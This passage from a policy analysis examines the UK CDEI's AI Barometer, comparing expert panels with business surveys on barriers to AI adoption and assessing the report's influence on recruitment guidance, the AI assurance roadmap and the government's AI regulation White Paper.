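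The difference in questions explains much of this. A firm can be sure enough of the law to go ahead and still welcome advice, particularly if somebody else pays for it. Large majorities of users also said yes to free technical support (79%) and tax relief (77%), but only 45% thought that campaigns to improve public trust would be useful, and 40% thought they would not. Since users did not endorse every kind of help, their demand for legal help supports the experts on governance. The survey gives the experts little support on trust, because few users worried about public attitudes and fewer than half wanted campaigns to improve them.

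The panels also considered barriers that let harm continue, which the CDEI's definition includes. The low figure for bias as a barrier is not evidence that bias is rare. When a hiring tool discriminates, applicants suffer most of the harm, so the bias may not hold back the employer's use of AI. An employer that never tests for bias also has no reason to name it as an obstacle. In the survey, 31% of small users and 38% of larger ones had asked vendors to prove that their technology had been audited for bias or other deficiencies.

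Bias against groups of people may also be irrelevant to some firms, such as those that use software to predict how many boxes they need. About half of users applied the technology in marketing and sales and about a third in supply chains, where a mistake often has no great effect on anyone's life. The experts were discussing recruitment and education, where a mistake can have such an effect. The survey's published results do not break down barriers by what the technology was for, so they cannot be used to distinguish firms for which bias is irrelevant from careless ones.

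The CDEI suggested that barriers change as firms adopt the technology, with doubts about its value coming first and shortages of money and skills later. If so, legal problems might appear only with extensive use, which was still uncommon in 2021. Extensive users' greater demand for legal support fits this explanation. However, the share of firms that named legal uncertainty as a barrier did not rise steadily with adoption. It was 16% among non-users without plans to adopt, 21% among those with plans and 19% among users. Extensive users may also differ from other firms in ways besides experience, such as size. The CDEI would have needed to interview the same firms again later to show that barriers change with adoption.

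Differences in the questions and in who suffers the harm explain more of the disagreement between experts and firms than the stage of adoption does. The firms probably knew more about what delayed their own projects, and the experts about what might go wrong for other people. But the experts seem to have underrated money. Firms mentioned it more than twice as often as the law in every group except those planning to adopt AI, where it was nearly twice as often, and non-users without plans, where the gap was smaller.

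### The government's 2026 research

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a larger survey, with telephone interviews of 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), 16% used AI, 5% planned to and 80% did neither. Among firms without plans to use AI, 81% had not identified a use for it. This is consistent with the 2021 survey, in which limited benefit was the main reason for not using AI.

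In 2021, cost was the barrier most often named by firms already using AI. When DSIT later asked such firms what hindered wider adoption, 54% named limited skills, 37% a lack of tools or platforms, 26% unclear regulation, 25% cost and 24% ethical concerns. One likely reason is that many firms now use ready-made text generators, which can be free or come with software they already have. In 2024, 27% of AI users spent nothing on AI. Unclear regulation was a more common concern among firms planning to adopt AI, at 43%.

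DSIT's figures imply that a lack of identified use was a significant barrier for about 44% of all firms, limited skills for about 36% and ethical concerns for about 18%. DSIT itself reported that firms considered ethical concerns the most significant barrier, which seems to support the experts of 2021, but it asked only the firms that had named a barrier to rate it. Of all firms, 22% named ethical concerns, and 80% of those called them significant. These concerns included job losses as well as bias, according to some of the firms that DSIT interviewed at length.

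The two surveys differ too much to show a trend. DSIT included firms with as few as five employees, and about half of its weighted sample had fewer than ten, while the CDEI's 2021 survey covered only firms with at least ten. DSIT excluded education and health, which the CDEI had covered, and added construction and hospitality. It asked about AI, including text generators, while the CDEI had asked about data-driven technology more broadly. DSIT weighted its results by sector and size, but only 9% of the businesses it called completed an interview, and those that did may have been unusually interested in technology.

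Survey results also depend on which answers respondents can choose. YouGov found that 39% of UK businesses were concerned about accuracy or reliability, which was not an option on DSIT's list. According to The Next Web (2026), official statistics from 2026 show that 41% of businesses had no barriers to adoption, whereas only 3% of DSIT's sample said they had no technical barriers. Given such large differences, readers should have little confidence in the exact percentages or the order of the middling barriers. The finding that most non-users see no use for AI is more reliable, because it appeared in both government surveys despite their different samples and questions.

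## How the findings were used in UK policy

Alongside the Barometer, the CDEI named four policies it expected to lower the barriers: a transparency standard for the public sector, a guide to buying recruitment software, a roadmap for AI assurance, and a White Paper on regulating AI. The first three had been published by 17 December 2021, and the government had already promised the White Paper. The Barometer's publication therefore cannot have prompted any of them, but the research behind it may have shaped their content.

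| Policy | Published | Main barrier | Evidence of the Barometer's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency standard | November 2021 | Low trust | Shared subject only |
| Recruitment guidance | 7 December 2021 | Unclear governance; buyers' lack of information | The CDEI's own statement; no mention in the guidance |
| Assurance roadmap | 8 December 2021 | Buyers' lack of information; low trust | Citation of the business survey, not of the panels |
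| White Paper on AI regulation | 29 March 2023 | Unclear governance | Two citations in the preparatory paper of July 2022 |

### The transparency standard

The CDEI worked with the Cabinet Office's Central Digital and Data Office on the standard that public bodies use to report how they use algorithms in their decisions. The two organisations later published the first reports from their pilots, as the CDEI announced on its blog, *Trustworthy innovation*.

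In 2020 the CDEI named poor transparency as one cause of public distrust. But the recruitment panel complained mostly about private vendors that kept their methods and test results secret. The standard is for the public sector, so private employers learn nothing from it when choosing software to score CVs. In its launch post for the Barometer, the CDEI listed the standard among the work "already helping to tackle these challenges", but did not say that the panels had influenced the standard.

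### The recruitment guidance

The CDEI wrote the guidance with the Recruitment and Employment Confederation (REC), an industry body for recruiters. *Data-driven tools in recruitment guidance* is mainly for recruiters who buy tools from outside suppliers. It sets out what to do before and during purchase, and before, during and after use. The REC and the CDEI explain how data protection and equality law apply, and list questions for vendors, such as which scientific studies support a tool. They advise particular caution about software sold as able to read emotions from video interviews. The guidance deals with two of the barriers: the law is scattered, and buyers cannot judge the products.

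The REC and CDEI guidance describes how an employer can test a hiring tool for bias. The employer first records how far applicants from different groups got in earlier hiring rounds, then compares this with the same figures collected while the tool is in use, and investigates if, for example, fewer women now get through. If the earlier hiring was biased, a tool that copied the bias would pass this test, so the REC and the CDEI suggest that employers also look at the make-up of the workforce they recruit from.

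They also warn that a vendor may have tested its product against American law. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a tool has an adverse impact if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 42% of women, women pass at 84% of the men's rate. The vendor can report that the tool meets the US rule, but a British employer might still have to justify the gap. The legal duty not to discriminate falls on the recruiter or employer, not on the vendor.

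In its press release for the Barometer, the CDEI described the guidance as "building on insights from the AI Barometer", but the guidance does not mention the Barometer. In it, the REC and the CDEI say it originated in the CDEI's earlier review of algorithmic bias, which had recommended such a guide. The CDEI gave the same origin in its launch post for the guidance, *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data-driven tools* (2021), and added that a parliamentary group had found uncertainty about how to hold developers to account.

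Even in the Barometer's recruitment chapter, the CDEI connects the guidance with the bias review. The chapter also describes the guidance as unfinished, although it had come out ten days before the Barometer, so CDEI staff were probably working on both at once. Each could easily have influenced the other, but the bias review is much more likely than the Barometer to have prompted the guidance.

### The assurance roadmap and what followed

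AI assurance covers audits, tests, certification and similar checks that give evidence that an AI system is trustworthy. In the National AI Strategy, the government had committed the CDEI to producing a plan for it. The CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) divided the task into an information problem, which is finding out reliably whether a system works as claimed, and a communication problem, which is explaining the result to people who cannot check it themselves. Schools had faced both problems with edtech.

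The CDEI set six priorities: demand for assurance, a market of providers, technical standards, a recognised profession, regulation with requirements that auditors can check, and independent research. In the extended version of the roadmap (2021), it wrote that without agreed standards, existing AI "auditing" was closer to advice and relied heavily on the auditor's judgement. It also warned of "ethics washing", in which firms commission checks mainly to protect their reputation. A check can also be too narrow to give buyers the information they need, as HireVue's bias audit was.

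The 2021 research did have an influence here before it was published. The CDEI cited the Business Innovation Survey, then "forthcoming", for the finding that over a fifth of non-users planning to adopt AI were uncertain about regulation and legal responsibility. But it used the figure only to illustrate an argument based on other work. Its list of evidence covered literature reviews, comparisons with established assurance industries, expert workshops and interviews, and pilot projects, and did not include the Barometer's panels.

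A year later, the CDEI published *Industry Temperature Check* (2022), a study of what kept firms from using assurance. It drew on two ministerial roundtables, a symposium with the trade association techUK, interviews, and an online survey with 41 respondents. The study covered recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles, but not education. Many participants in recruitment had not known that they might need to monitor a tool after buying it. They also asked for more guidance on their responsibilities. The CDEI and the REC had published a guide a year earlier, and the CDEI promised to keep promoting it.

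The study does not name the Barometer but lists very similar recruitment risks, including low accuracy, the failure of consent, the lack of a specific regulatory framework and regulators' limited resources. CDEI staff probably reused their earlier work. The study is a weak independent check on the panels. Its survey was small, with apparently fewer respondents in recruitment than in the other two sectors, and one roundtable consisted of assurance providers, who would gain from higher demand for assurance.

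The REC and the CDEI followed the 2021 recruitment guidance with three short guides to particular kinds of tool, the last of which was *Automated Sifting Tools*. DSIT then combined the recruitment guidance with the assurance work in *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, which matches assurance methods to each stage of buying and using a system. DSIT describes the 2021 guidance as that document's predecessor, so any influence from the Barometer is indirect.

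### The White Paper on AI regulation

The clearest evidence of influence is in DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the policy paper that prepared the way for the White Paper. DCMS cited the 2021 Barometer twice, first to support its statement that stakeholders often highlight the ambiguity of UK law on AI. DCMS added that this was a particular problem for smaller businesses without legal support, a point the recruitment panel had also made.

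The second citation is the 70% figure from the business survey, which DCMS used to support its claim that unclear and inconsistent regulation risked "harming business confidence and ultimately limiting growth". The survey is weak evidence for that claim, because a firm can want more legal information even if unclear law isn't holding it back. DCMS also attributed the figure to "surveyed businesses" rather than to users of data-driven technology, repeating the mistake in the CDEI's press release in a paper that ministers presented to Parliament.

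DCMS proposed six principles based on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Existing regulators would interpret them for their own fields and consider guidance or voluntary measures first. This approach suited the recruitment panel's wish for guidance specific to its context, but DCMS did not say it chose the approach because of the Barometer.

The White Paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), reduced the principles to five: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the means to contest a decision. DSIT gave them no legal force at first. It expected to require regulators to have due regard to them later, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without such a duty. In its summary, DSIT attributed concern about the "complex patchwork of legal requirements" to feedback from across industry, without mentioning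 the Barometer. The CDEI had also used the word "patchwork", but UK law on AI is so often described that way that the shared word doesn't show influence.

Relying on existing regulators suits some sectors better than others. Finance has the Financial Conduct Authority, but recruitment has no regulator of its own, as the CDEI pointed out in its 2022 study. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission each cover part of it. The ICO can fine an employer for breaking data protection law, but the Commission cannot issue fines for discrimination. The panel had called unclear governance the greatest barrier in recruitment, yet the government chose a remedy that depends on regulators agreeing who should act. DSIT planned central functions to help the regulators coordinate.

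### Education and transport

None of the four policies was specific to education. The law firm DWF's *Artificial intelligence update January 2022* (2022) reports that the CDEI was "exploring future work in education", a much vaguer commitment than those it made for the other two sectors. Ofqual's later response to AI-written coursework cannot be credited to the Barometer, because the CDEI had not discussed such coursework.

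By the time it published the assurance roadmap, the CDEI was advising the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on law for self-driving vehicles. It issued proposals for regulating these vehicles in August 2022, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. But the Barometer did not name self-driving vehicles among the main opportunities for transport.

The Department for Transport's *Transport artificial intelligence action plan* (2025) is closer to the panel's subject because it covers AI across the whole transport system. The department presents the plan as a follow-up to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of the same year and does not mention the Barometer in its announcement.

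### The end of the series

The CDEI seems never to have published a third edition. Its priorities had begun to change before the second came out. In a blog post about its new advisory board, it said it would concentrate on "enabling trustworthy innovation in the real-world". A broad survey of risks suited this aim less well than the CDEI's original task of anticipating problems, which may be why the series ended. The CDEI later became DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

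The CDEI continued to track public opinion through a survey designed to be repeated, which it began in December 2021. The survey used a nationally representative online sample of 4,000 people and another 200 without internet access (*Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time*, 2022). It ran for at least three waves, so it could show change over time, which the Barometer could not. In its 2022 policy paper, DCMS cited the Barometer and also this survey's finding that 31% of respondents were concerned that the benefits of data and AI would not be felt equally.

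### The barriers in 2026

In the 2021 roadmap, the CDEI said it wanted the UK to have a "thriving and effective" assurance industry within five years, or by December 2026. Its model was the UK's cyber security industry, which in 2019 had 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. When the UK government published its later *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, buyers had more help than in 2021, but the government still called AI assurance an "emerging sector" and was still planning how to remove the barriers to its growth.

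Employers have also been slow to change their practices. The voluntary 2021 guidance told them to keep testing their tools for bias, but few of the employers in the ICO's 2026 report did so regularly. Businesses in DSIT's survey still commonly complained that regulation was unclear. The government was still consulting in 2026 on the monitoring of workers, one of the recruitment panel's two main worries.

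### How much influence the Barometer had

One objection is that the CDEI diagnosed problems its own programme was already set up to address. Its 2021/22 programme covered access to data, AI assurance and public-sector projects. The Barometer then called for clearer guidance and better product assurance, days after the CDEI had published guidance and an assurance roadmap. Many firms in the business survey reported a shortage of money, but the Barometer did not list this as a common barrier, and none of the four policies dealt with it.

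The CDEI could reply that more than 80 outside panellists supplied the judgements. This is a good answer for the risks, which panellists rated before the workshops. Some of the results also did not suit the CDEI's plans. Staff who wanted to justify their own programme are unlikely to have steered the recruitment panel towards the monitoring of workers, which none of the four policies covered. The reply is weaker for the barriers, which the policies were supposed to lower. Panellists discussed the barriers, but CDEI staff selected them and wrote them up.

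In 2020 the CDEI had already named uncoordinated policy and poor transparency as barriers, so the overlap may also exist because its 2021 programme was partly a response to the first edition. That would count as influence, but none of the three documents (the recruitment guidance, the roadmap and the 2022 policy paper) credits the 2020 Barometer.

Officials cited the Barometer in support of plans they already had, such as clarifying the rules on AI. They had no such plans for addressing the panels' concerns about workplace monitoring or schools' difficulty in choosing edtech, and no known policy on either cites the Barometer. The report probably helped officials argue for policies they had already chosen, but there is little sign that it changed their choices.
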